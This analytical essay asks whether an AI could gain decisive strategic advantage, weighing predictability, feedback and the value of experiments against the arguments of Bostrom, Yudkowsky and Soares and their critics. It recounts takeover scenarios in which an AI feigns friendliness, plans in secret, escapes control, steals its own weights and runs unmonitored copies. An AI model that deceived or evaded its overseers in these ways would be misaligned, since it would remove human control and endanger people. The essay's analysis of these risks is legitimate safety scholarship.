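# Whether the world is predictable enough, and thinking scarce enough, for an AI to gain decisive strategic advantage

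## Decisive strategic advantage and the two premises behind it

In the study of AI risk, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many scenarios in which a capable AI overpowers every rival follow the book's reasoning that a system far more intelligent than people would gain power by planning and inventing better than they do.

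The step from intelligence to power needs an argument. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a series of chapter summaries written for an online reading group in 2014, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to a fairly small gain in brain size and complexity over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger gain before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were a mouse and an elephant, which has a far larger brain but does not rule over mice.

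Two assumptions would close the gap that Davis points to. The first is that the world is predictable enough for long plans to work, and the second is that the main thing such plans lack is thinking.

### What the terms mean

The definition of decisive strategic advantage is demanding. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant power may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

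The atomic bomb illustrates the difference. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in the same reading-group series, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had dropped its first few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. They disagreed about what the survivors would do next, and a claim of decisive strategic advantage has to cover that as well as the destruction itself. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) makes this requirement explicit with a stricter definition, under which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

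A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, sets out the three forms that Bostrom's book distinguishes:

- A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.
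- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans can do things that no amount of training will teach another animal.

The forms suit different work. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence does best on tasks that split into parts, while a speed superintelligence would experience the outside world as very slow. That slowness could be a problem, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one would also experience the wait for a cell culture to grow as a thousand times longer. Bostrom expects each form to be able to create the others eventually, so the differences between them may not last.

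His book also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: strategizing, intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing, which means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, matters most here. *Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI would therefore have to plan substantially better than all the world's governments, armies and companies combined, not just better than any living general. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, it does this in secret, with a robust long-term plan, before it acts openly.

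Takeoff is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His model of it is a simple ratio, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Suppose the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, so that O = aI + b, while R stays constant. Intelligence then grows exponentially. But Benthall, whose paper sets out to refute Bostrom's argument, points out that R may rise too, as the system uses up the easy improvements. If R also grows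 linearly with I, the ratio levels off at a constant, growth becomes linear, and no explosion takes place.

The pace matters because rivals improve too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Grace's post, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He also had doubts about scale, because a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries.

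### The two premises

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, calls human brain power "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. This comes close to stating the bottleneck premise, which is that thinking, rather than experiments, materials, access or permission, mainly limits a plan. He also expects a superintelligence to be "super-effective at creating plans and strategies". That expectation relies on the predictability premise, which is that an agent can foresee outcomes well enough for a long plan to succeed.

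Both premises come in a strong and a weak form, and an argument that sinks the strong form can leave the weak one afloat.

| Premise | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Before it begins, a sufficiently intelligent agent can foresee the results of a long series of actions, including its opponents' replies, well enough for the plan to succeed without revision. | The agent can foresee the results of its next few actions well enough, and better than its rivals can, to make progress while it corrects its course. |
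| Bottleneck | Thinking is the only serious limit. With enough of it, the delays that come from experiments, materials, access and permission become too short to matter. | Thinking is one of the main limits in enough important fields that a large surplus of it produces a lead which rivals cannot close in time. |

Takahashi offers something like a threshold for the weak form of the predictability premise. To dominate a rival by prediction, an agent must see further ahead than both the rival's response time and the communication delays on either side. That might mean seconds or minutes in a computer intrusion and years in an arms race. He doubts that a small edge would be enough, because the computation many problems require grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables, so each further gain in foresight tends to take much more computation than the one before. He argues that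 an agent must be able to predict the entire open system, including disturbances from the environment, to secure a decisive advantage, which comes close to the strong form of the premise.

Neither premise implies the other. A plant breeder can predict with some confidence the proportions of offspring a cross will produce, but still has to wait a season for each generation. An online advertiser can test a thousand versions of a message in an afternoon, at almost no cost, without learning whether the governing coalition will survive the winter.

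The consequences also depend on which premise fails. An agent acts fast but is often wrong when the world is hard to predict and experiments are quick. If the world is predictable but experiments are slow, the agent knows what it wants to do but has to wait for them like everyone else, which gives its rivals time to notice what it is doing.

They are not entirely separate in practice, however. Benthall lists four ways an agent might improve its predictions: it can compute its inferences more accurately, compute them faster, start from better prior beliefs, or obtain better data. By rewriting its own software, the agent can improve accuracy until its calculations are perfect and speed until it reaches the limit of its hardware. In Benthall's model it has no intelligent way to choose a better prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the agent believes before it sees any data, and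 it has to collect the data from the world. So when a forecast is poor for lack of data, improving it requires more observation, which may be slow. This is a good argument against an AI that becomes an oracle by self-modification alone, but it has much less force against one that can buy servers and install sensors, and Benthall himself says that it is not decisive.

### Prediction, control and feedback

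Being able to predict what will happen is different from being able to control it, which means bringing about a chosen result. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it, while a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any forecast of the weather. For control, an agent needs some knowledge of what its own actions do, the means to take them, and enough time to act before a disturbance becomes too large for those means to correct.

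Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, to predict which actions will best further one's goals. This is prediction of a narrower kind than forecasting the state of the world, and an agent could be good at it while its general forecasts were poor. (In chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, it takes some mathematics to say how far control can outlast prediction.)

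Much depends on whether the agent can revise its plan as it goes. A fixed plan is a sequence of actions chosen in advance and not revised. With feedback, the agent observes results as the plan proceeds and corrects its next action. Sotala retells a case from Klein's 1999 study of expert decision-making, in which a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and much too hot for a small fire. The lieutenant ordered his crew out, and then the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was burning in a basement he did not know existed. His forecast was wrong, but he made the right decision because he noticed in time that the fire was not behaving as he expected.

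Skill depends on feedback, which is a problem for anyone planning something unprecedented. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by Shanteau (1992), in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and court judges perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. An AI that meant to take over the world could practise parts of the takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, but it could not rehearse all of it against its real opponents.

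Statisticians call an agent's uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatory if no knowledge would. Uncertainty about a face-down card is epistemic, since anyone can turn the card over. An example of aleatory uncertainty, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, is when a particular radioactive atom will decay, because no measurement can reveal the time in advance.

Most of what a planner wants to know lies somewhere between the card and the atom. Sotala names three limits on any long-term forecast: uncertainty in the data, uncertainty in the model and the available computing time. A more intelligent agent could build a better model and make better use of its computers. Uncertainty in the data is harder to reduce, because for many kinds of prediction each extension of the forecast requires exponentially more measurements. More measurements could remove this uncertainty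 in principle, but at some point no agent can take enough of them.

Sotala nonetheless thinks that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, because prediction can have limits without humans being anywhere near them. That seems right, but the argument gives no estimate of how far humans are from those limits, and there is no reason to expect the distance to be the same for predicting protein chemistry as for predicting coups.

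### A plan of twenty steps

Suppose a fixed plan has twenty necessary steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes the plan with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the probability is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Making a fifth as many mistakes therefore more than doubles the agent's chance of success, which is one reason to think better judgement helps most in long plans.

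If the less reliable agent notices every failed step and retries it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing the plan becomes 0.9975^20, or about 95%. To do as well without retries, the agent would need to be right 99.75% of the time at each step, a twentyfold cut in its error rate. In this example, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of completing the plan more than improving per-step reliability from 95% to 99% does.

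A takeover probably would not offer such second chances. A bridge-builder can redo a failed weld, and the failure does not make the next attempt harder. If an AI fails to copy itself to an outside server and the operators notice, they may shut it down, and if they don't, they will guard the next server better. Twenty steps at 95% produce one failed first attempt on average, so the plan's chances depend heavily on whether that failure exposes it. Suppose half of all failures expose the plan and end it, and the AI can retry the others once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.97375, and the whole plan with probability 59%.

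Failures can also share a cause. An agent that has misjudged how a bank verifies its customers will probably fail the second time for the same reason. If a retry works only half the time, the plan succeeds 60% of the time.

| Conditions | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% per step, no retries | 36% |
| 99% per step, no retries | 82% |
| 95% per step, one retry after any failure | 95% |
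| The same, but half of all failures expose the plan | 59% |
| The same, with no exposure, but a retry works only half the time | 60% |

If the steps are correlated, a fixed plan tends to succeed more than 36% of the time, and feedback tends to add less than the full jump to 95%. In the extreme case, all twenty steps depend on one assumption, which has a 95% chance of being true. The fixed plan then succeeds 95% of the time, and retries add nothing.

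A careful planner would also put the steps whose failure looks innocent first and the irrevocable ones last. How much this helps depends on who is watching, and on whether the agent can predict which failures people will see as innocent.

One view is that superior intelligence is enough for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A second is that unpredictability and slow experiments reduce the advantage that intelligence gives. A third is that an AI could take control even if both premises fail in their strong form. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether chaos limits control as well as prediction, how well anyone can forecast and influence people and political events, how much time better thinking saves in work that depends on experiments, and how well AI agents have carried out long plans so far.

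## The view that superior intelligence is enough

The best-known defenders of this view are Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky laid out much of the case in essays from 2008, and he and Soares restated it for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the three claims to know how an AI would take over. They think one can still be confident of the outcome, because a much better thinker would need fewer experiments than people do and would find methods its opponents had never considered.

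### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess the next move, he would pick the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief still lets him predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won, and that prediction can turn out false.

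In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will arrive, and he would be just as sure if the friend lived in a different district. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI has a goal that conflicts with human control.
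2. It is much better than its opponents at reaching goals in the world they share.
3. It will therefore probably reach its goal, whatever actions it chooses.

Bostrom similarly draws conclusions about a superintelligence "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt. He limits these conclusions to cases where the AI has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

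This is a fair reply to anyone who won't believe in the danger until they hear exactly how the AI would win, since a club player can't say how Kasparov would beat him either. But the argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Kasparov's reputation rests on a long record of games, and the friend has presumably driven to the airport before. Nobody has a record of any agent taking over the modern world, so confidence in the second step needs another basis. Competence also helps little if the goal is out of reach, as when an excellent driver has five minutes to catch a flight from the other side of the city.

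A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine, whose ball also ends up in a predictable place by an unpredictable path. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but the commenter argued that even a probability for each of Kasparov's choices would not be enough, and that the observer has to know he is trying to win. Kasparov responds to his opponent's moves, and the friend takes another street if one is closed. Both rely on feedback, so the argument that superior intelligence is enough does not need the strong form of the predictability premise, in which the agent foresees everything before it starts.

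### Chess at a handicap

Chess is the game in which it is easiest to measure how far machines have surpassed people. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the engine Stockfish at 3700 and the human record at 2882. The formula then gives Stockfish about 99% of the points against the best human player in history. According to the same essay, Stockfish does not understand the game better than every human in every situation, and it wins regardless. An AI might likewise defeat people without being better than them at everything.

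With gaps this large, upsets come mostly from outside the game. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, uses the ratings to estimate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, then adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. (titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who writes about AI risk.)

But an AI that set out to overpower humanity would not start with equal material. It would have no army or factories, and its opponents would own the computers it ran on, so handicap games are the better comparison. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, after starting two pawns down.

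*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* estimates the effect of larger handicaps. It uses a rating of about 3500 for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and chess master Larry Kaufman's rule that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. By this estimate, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. The same rule can be applied to smaller handicaps by counting a knight as three pawns and a rook as five, the usual values in chess books.

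| Handicap | Effective rating of a 3500 engine | Expected score against a 2500 grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3500 | 99.7% |
| Two pawns | 3100 | 97% |
| Knight | 2900 | 91% |
| Rook | 2500 | 50% |
| Queen | 1500 | 0.3% |

These figures are calculated rather than taken from actual games, and the rule behind them is crude. A lost pawn decides games between masters much more often than games between beginners, so no single exchange rate can hold at every level. The figures may also underestimate the engine, because an ordinary engine is designed to choose moves that work against good replies, and when it is a rook down against a human it would do better to set traps.

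Still, the table reasonably illustrates that skill can make up for a moderate deficit in material, but not for a large enough one. Nobody knows how far behind in resources an AI would start against humanity. Unlike a chess player, it could also add to its resources during the contest, for instance by earning money or copying itself, and its opponents could switch it off.

Chess also has no randomness or hidden information. A commenter on the experiment *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that people act under great uncertainty in the real world, so an advantage in intelligence shows only on average over a very long time. The advantage might not matter in a single contest for control of the world, just as a much smarter person would struggle to beat a meteorologist at forecasting the weather a year ahead. This is a good point about one-shot forecasts, but it is weaker against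 a player that can act and then correct its mistakes. The commenter suggested as much, saying that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year in advance.

### Learning more from the same data

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the usual source for the claim that a better thinker needs less evidence. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second. Each change carries one bit. After about a month and a half, astronomers have 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of another universe with its own physics. The second picture arrives ten years later and confirms one of the two leading theories about that universe's shape. The third forces a major revision of the laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect.

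Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favoured hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability still spread over the hypotheses, so *n* bits can at best single out one of 2^*n* equally likely hypotheses. Twenty bits would pick out about one in a million, and the first picture in the story has over four million bits. The actual amount of information would be much lower, because a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis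 a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates all of them on each new bit. This would take infinite computing power, but he uses it to show how much room there is above human performance.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, repeats the argument and adds that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go suits the argument unusually well because AlphaZero had the complete rules, so each game it played against itself was a perfectly accurate experiment that took very little computation. Nobody has a similarly complete set of rules for how a living cell behaves.

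titotal replied to the falling apple at length. Two apples in a webcam video fall at the same rate, in the same direction, and do not move towards each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the theory that masses attract. The attraction is there, but between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart it comes to a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes each apple with billions of times that force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. As titotal puts the general point, scientists have to isolate variables, and an experiment that does so does not happen by accident.

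Too many theories also fit the video. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. Newton's theory requires an invisible object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, and an observer who prefers simple theories would count that against it. More frames help less and less, because once the observer knows that apples accelerate at a constant rate, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

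Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the equations of physics take very little space to write down, perhaps less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of video contain more than enough bits to select them. But a theory that predicts the video also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that description may be far longer than the laws. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering general relativity, while titotal mainly attacks the stronger claim that the AI would think the theory fairly likely. The objection to the stronger claim seems right, and the weaker claim is of little use to an AI that has to decide what to build.

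None of this settles much about a real AI, as titotal acknowledges, because it would have far more than three frames and could read most of what scientists have ever published. The important question is how many unnoticed conclusions the existing data contain, and the answer probably varies a great deal between fields.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there are many. Their book's website takes up the matter in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which starts with a concession. If two hours of a three-hour shopping trip go on travel by horse, a car ten times as fast reduces the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, an improvement of only 2.5 times. They argue that AI would do better than this, since thinking can replace some experiments and shorten others. An AI could:

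- find the answer in observations that someone has already made
- look for a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel
- combine several tests into one and untangle the results by thinking
- build better equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try
- build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

Their main historical case is general relativity. They count eight years before astronomers tested it on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, though the theory was finished in 1915, less than four years before the test. They argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse because the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. But astronomers had found that anomaly through precise telescope observations over a very long period, and Einstein could do without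 a new experiment because he had their data. An AI would inherit similarly useful data in some fields but very little in others, probably including molecular machines of a kind that no one has ever built.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also cites the Human Genome Project, which took thirteen years instead of fifteen and finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget after researchers improved their methods and equipment. The researchers did remove a bottleneck, but the time saved was modest. Another example is the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that assumed Einstein's theory and one that did not. It is easy to prepare for every possibility when there are only two. A machine with ten uncertain parts, each of which could work in one of two ways, has 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, and its designer would probably have to run some tests.

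### Routes that the opponent does not know

People can guard only against the attacks they can imagine. If physics allows many others, a better mind may find one that bypasses existing defences. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book, compare a war with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

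They also make the point with a parable, which the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces in its review. Gods compete for dominion through the species they sponsor, and the god of the hominids says he is about to win because of their brains. The redwood-god objects that no creature can think its way into orbit, and that a species would first have to evolve a metabolism that purifies rocket fuel. The objection proved wrong, since people did reach orbit, but they needed about two million years, and the last stretch involved factories and many exploded rockets. The parable therefore supports the claim that intelligence wins eventually much better than the claim that it wins quickly.

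The route these authors discuss most is nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. They use biology to show that such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, points out that algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes, the structures that make proteins inside cells, will build any protein they receive instructions for. Biology may also be far from the physical limit. The forces that fold a protein are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and evolution can only modify existing designs in small steps that are each useful on their own.

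This shows that extraordinary machines are possible, but not how long they take to invent. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit into a speck of dust at 100 atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, the 2-terabyte memory card that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses for comparison holds 1/57 of that amount in a larger volume. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly treat this as a success for Feynman's foresight, but it also shows that people can know for decades that something is possible and still be unable to build it. The authors expect AI to go much faster, so their case for speed depends on their claim that better thinking can replace most experiments.

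### What each scenario requires

*Superintelligence 8* describes four phases in Bostrom's takeover scenario. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. In the second phase, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. It then plans in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to. In the last phase, it acts openly.

In *That Alien Message*, humans live in a simulation and play the part of the AI. They persuade their slow-witted creators to connect them to the Internet. They then break into computers and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. *AGI Ruin* describes an AI with almost the same plan, which ends with microscopic "diamondoid bacteria" spreading through the atmosphere, entering people's bloodstreams and killing everyone at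 once.

The 2025 book tells the story of an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after that, then invents microscopic factories and uses them to cover the Earth in power plants.

The steps of these scenarios make different demands.

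| Scenario | Feedback is enough | Needs long-range prediction | Needs new physical technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four phases | Improving its own software; escaping control | Making a long-term plan that stays secret until the AI is strong enough | Perhaps the open phase, depending on the plan |
| *That Alien Message* | Learning the creators' psychology; persuading them; breaking into networks | Deciding how stupid to appear, long before the first reply | Three generations of self-assembling machines |
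| *AGI Ruin* | Getting online; ordering proteins; recruiting a helper | Spreading worldwide unnoticed and striking everywhere at once | The first tiny factory and the "bacteria" it builds |
| Sable | Stealing its weights; entering laboratories; improving itself | Starting a pandemic that harms people without ruining what the AI depends on | Microscopic factories and what they build |

For most of the early steps, the AI only needs to try something, see the result and adjust. If it fails to persuade one person, it can try another, as long as the first does not raise the alarm. It needs long-range prediction mainly because the plan has to stay secret, so it must foresee what people will notice and how they will interpret it. The decisive step in the last three scenarios is new physical technology. Without that technology, the AI would be at large but people would still control the physical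 world, and it would have to win by other means, such as running a great many copies of itself.

*That Alien Message* makes this step look easy partly because its humans think so fast. Three days for their creators last half a billion years for them, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the speed advantage of a superintelligence on existing hardware at 10,000 times or more. At 10,000 times, three days would feel like 82 years. Even at that speed, the century or so that the humans in the story need to solve their creators' version of the protein folding problem would pass in under four days. But waiting a day for a protein to be synthesised would feel like waiting 27 years.

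Critics used to say that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. *AGI Ruin* notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Yudkowsky is right that the critics underestimated what computation could do on this problem. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and no such collection exists for diamondoid machines.

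Kraus reads the Sable story as a list of places where people could have stopped the AI. Its developers could have taken its use of an unfamiliar internal language as a warning, the company could have protected the weights better, and the laboratories could have tightened security. He finds some of the carelessness implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. The authors could answer that Sable is only one example, and that an AI facing better defences would choose another route. This is a legitimate use of their argument about unknown routes, but it means that criticism of a particular story can't weaken their case, so the stories can't be evidence for it either.

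Kraus also points out that billions of highly competent AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agents to side with one another, since humans would not know how to control any of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, Bostrom's condition that the AI has no intellectual peers is not met, and the comparison with Kasparov and a weaker player does not hold.

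### Conquest by small forces

The other favourite analogy is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro are precedents for a takeover, because each defeated an empire with a few hundred men and only a moderate advantage in technology and experience.

However, the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Cortés lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, and he survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. Smallpox then swept through the city and killed its new ruler. When Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, most of the besiegers were indigenous. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war between two claimants to the Inca throne, and he too found allies among peoples the Incas had subdued.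 In Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal in the early sixteenth century without such help from European diseases, but he won only ports and sea routes, and the large inland states survived.

The analogy with Cortés is more informative about prediction than about intelligence, since nobody supposes that the Spaniards were smarter than the Aztecs. Cortés sailed without knowing that Tlaxcala existed, and he fought the Tlaxcalans before allying with them. He improvised, and he could recover from a disaster because his enemies were divided. An AI could try to do the same with rival governments and companies, if they kept competing with each other after noticing it.

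### Why brilliance and speed seldom win wars cheaply

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a political scientist's reasons to doubt that better thinking would win a modern war easily. Opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker must choose between a northern and a southern road, and the defender can hold only one of them. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever it is. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of its contests and take losses in the ones it won. His historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because the French and British misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had realised in time that it was coming through the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German army, so the plan would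 have been a gamble even if a better strategist had chosen it.

There are other limits on what speed can achieve. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army that depends on such weapons can advance only as fast as its factories replace them. Weisiger thinks AI would outperform people most at cyberattack, but he notes that cyberattacks cannot reliably get into a system physically disconnected from every network. Nuclear weapons would still deter a direct attack on the states that have them, because a single successful retaliation could do intolerable harm. Even complete victory on the battlefield may not bring control. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

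These arguments are strong when a state uses AI against another state, which is the case Weisiger has in mind, but they apply only partly to an AI acting for itself. A coin toss protects a defender who knows about both roads, but not if the attacker has found a third road that the defender doesn't know about. Deterrence requires a target, and an AI with copies in several countries may not offer one, although it would presumably want to avoid a nuclear war that destroyed its power supply. The failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are relevant to an AI that needs people to obey it, but much less so to one that intends to kill them, as in *AGI Ruin*. That AI would still need machines that can mine, build and repair everything it runs on without human workers, and it would have to develop them before anyone stopped it.

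## The view that unpredictability and slow experiments blunt the advantage

Other writers accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks, and most expect it to change the world a great deal, but they doubt that this superiority would let one system overpower everyone else. They think that long plans run into events nobody can foresee, and that more thinking cannot replace the experiments, materials and cooperation a plan needs.

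### Foresight and the length of the plan

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI able to plan years ahead, and ask how much better its plans would be than a human leader's. They answer by sketching a curve of skill against horizon, meaning how far ahead someone is trying to predict.

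At short horizons, the best possible forecast takes more skill as the horizon lengthens, because more distant events depend on more things. But the uncertainty that no skill can remove also grows. Many realistic systems become unpredictable at some finite horizon, beyond which even the most sophisticated forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb. For example, large computer weather models do very well over a few days but lose their advantage over historical averages at longer horizons. Barak and Edelman also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can, and to work on the ones in between.

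A small calculation produces the same pattern. In it, a quantity keeps 90% of its distance from its long-run average each day and also receives a random shock. One simple forecast is that the quantity will stay where it is, and another is that it will equal its long-run average. The best possible forecast for *h* days ahead multiplies today's distance from the average by 0.9^*h*. In units of the quantity's variance, the mean squared errors of the three forecasts are, in that order, 2(1 − 0.9^*h*), 1 and 1 − 0.9^(2*h*).

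| Days ahead | "Same as today" | Long-run average | Best possible forecast | Gain over the better simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 1.92 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

A perfect forecaster gains very little a day ahead, a lot a week ahead, and almost nothing a month ahead. Barak and Edelman think running a company or a country is close to the month-ahead case, because it involves long periods and large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They offer this as a judgement rather than a proof, and nobody has measured how far ahead the gain peaks for corporate strategy, let alone for a takeover.

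The curve describes a single forecast made in advance, but an agent with a distant goal can make a new one every day. This helps both the agent and its opponents. In the example, someone who forecasts perfectly one day at a time is only slightly more accurate than someone who assumes that tomorrow will be like today, though a trader could still get rich from an advantage that small if it recurred every day.

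*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, corrects one detail of the curve. The skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall at long horizons, since it can be very difficult to find good rules of thumb and learn when to apply them. The marginal benefit of intelligence does fall, meaning that each further increase in ability improves results by less. If only the marginal benefit falls, the most capable planner still wins more often than the others, though by a smaller margin, whereas an ordinary person could do as well as anyone if the skill needed fell too.

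AI Impacts uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has none, since most people learn as children to force a draw, while chess has a lot. In pinball, no player can plan a shot through more than a few bounces, so a machine would have to win by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. Because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. On this reading, Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap, but not one close to zero. That seems fair, because their curve does not show how large the gap is at the horizons where skill helps.

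### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

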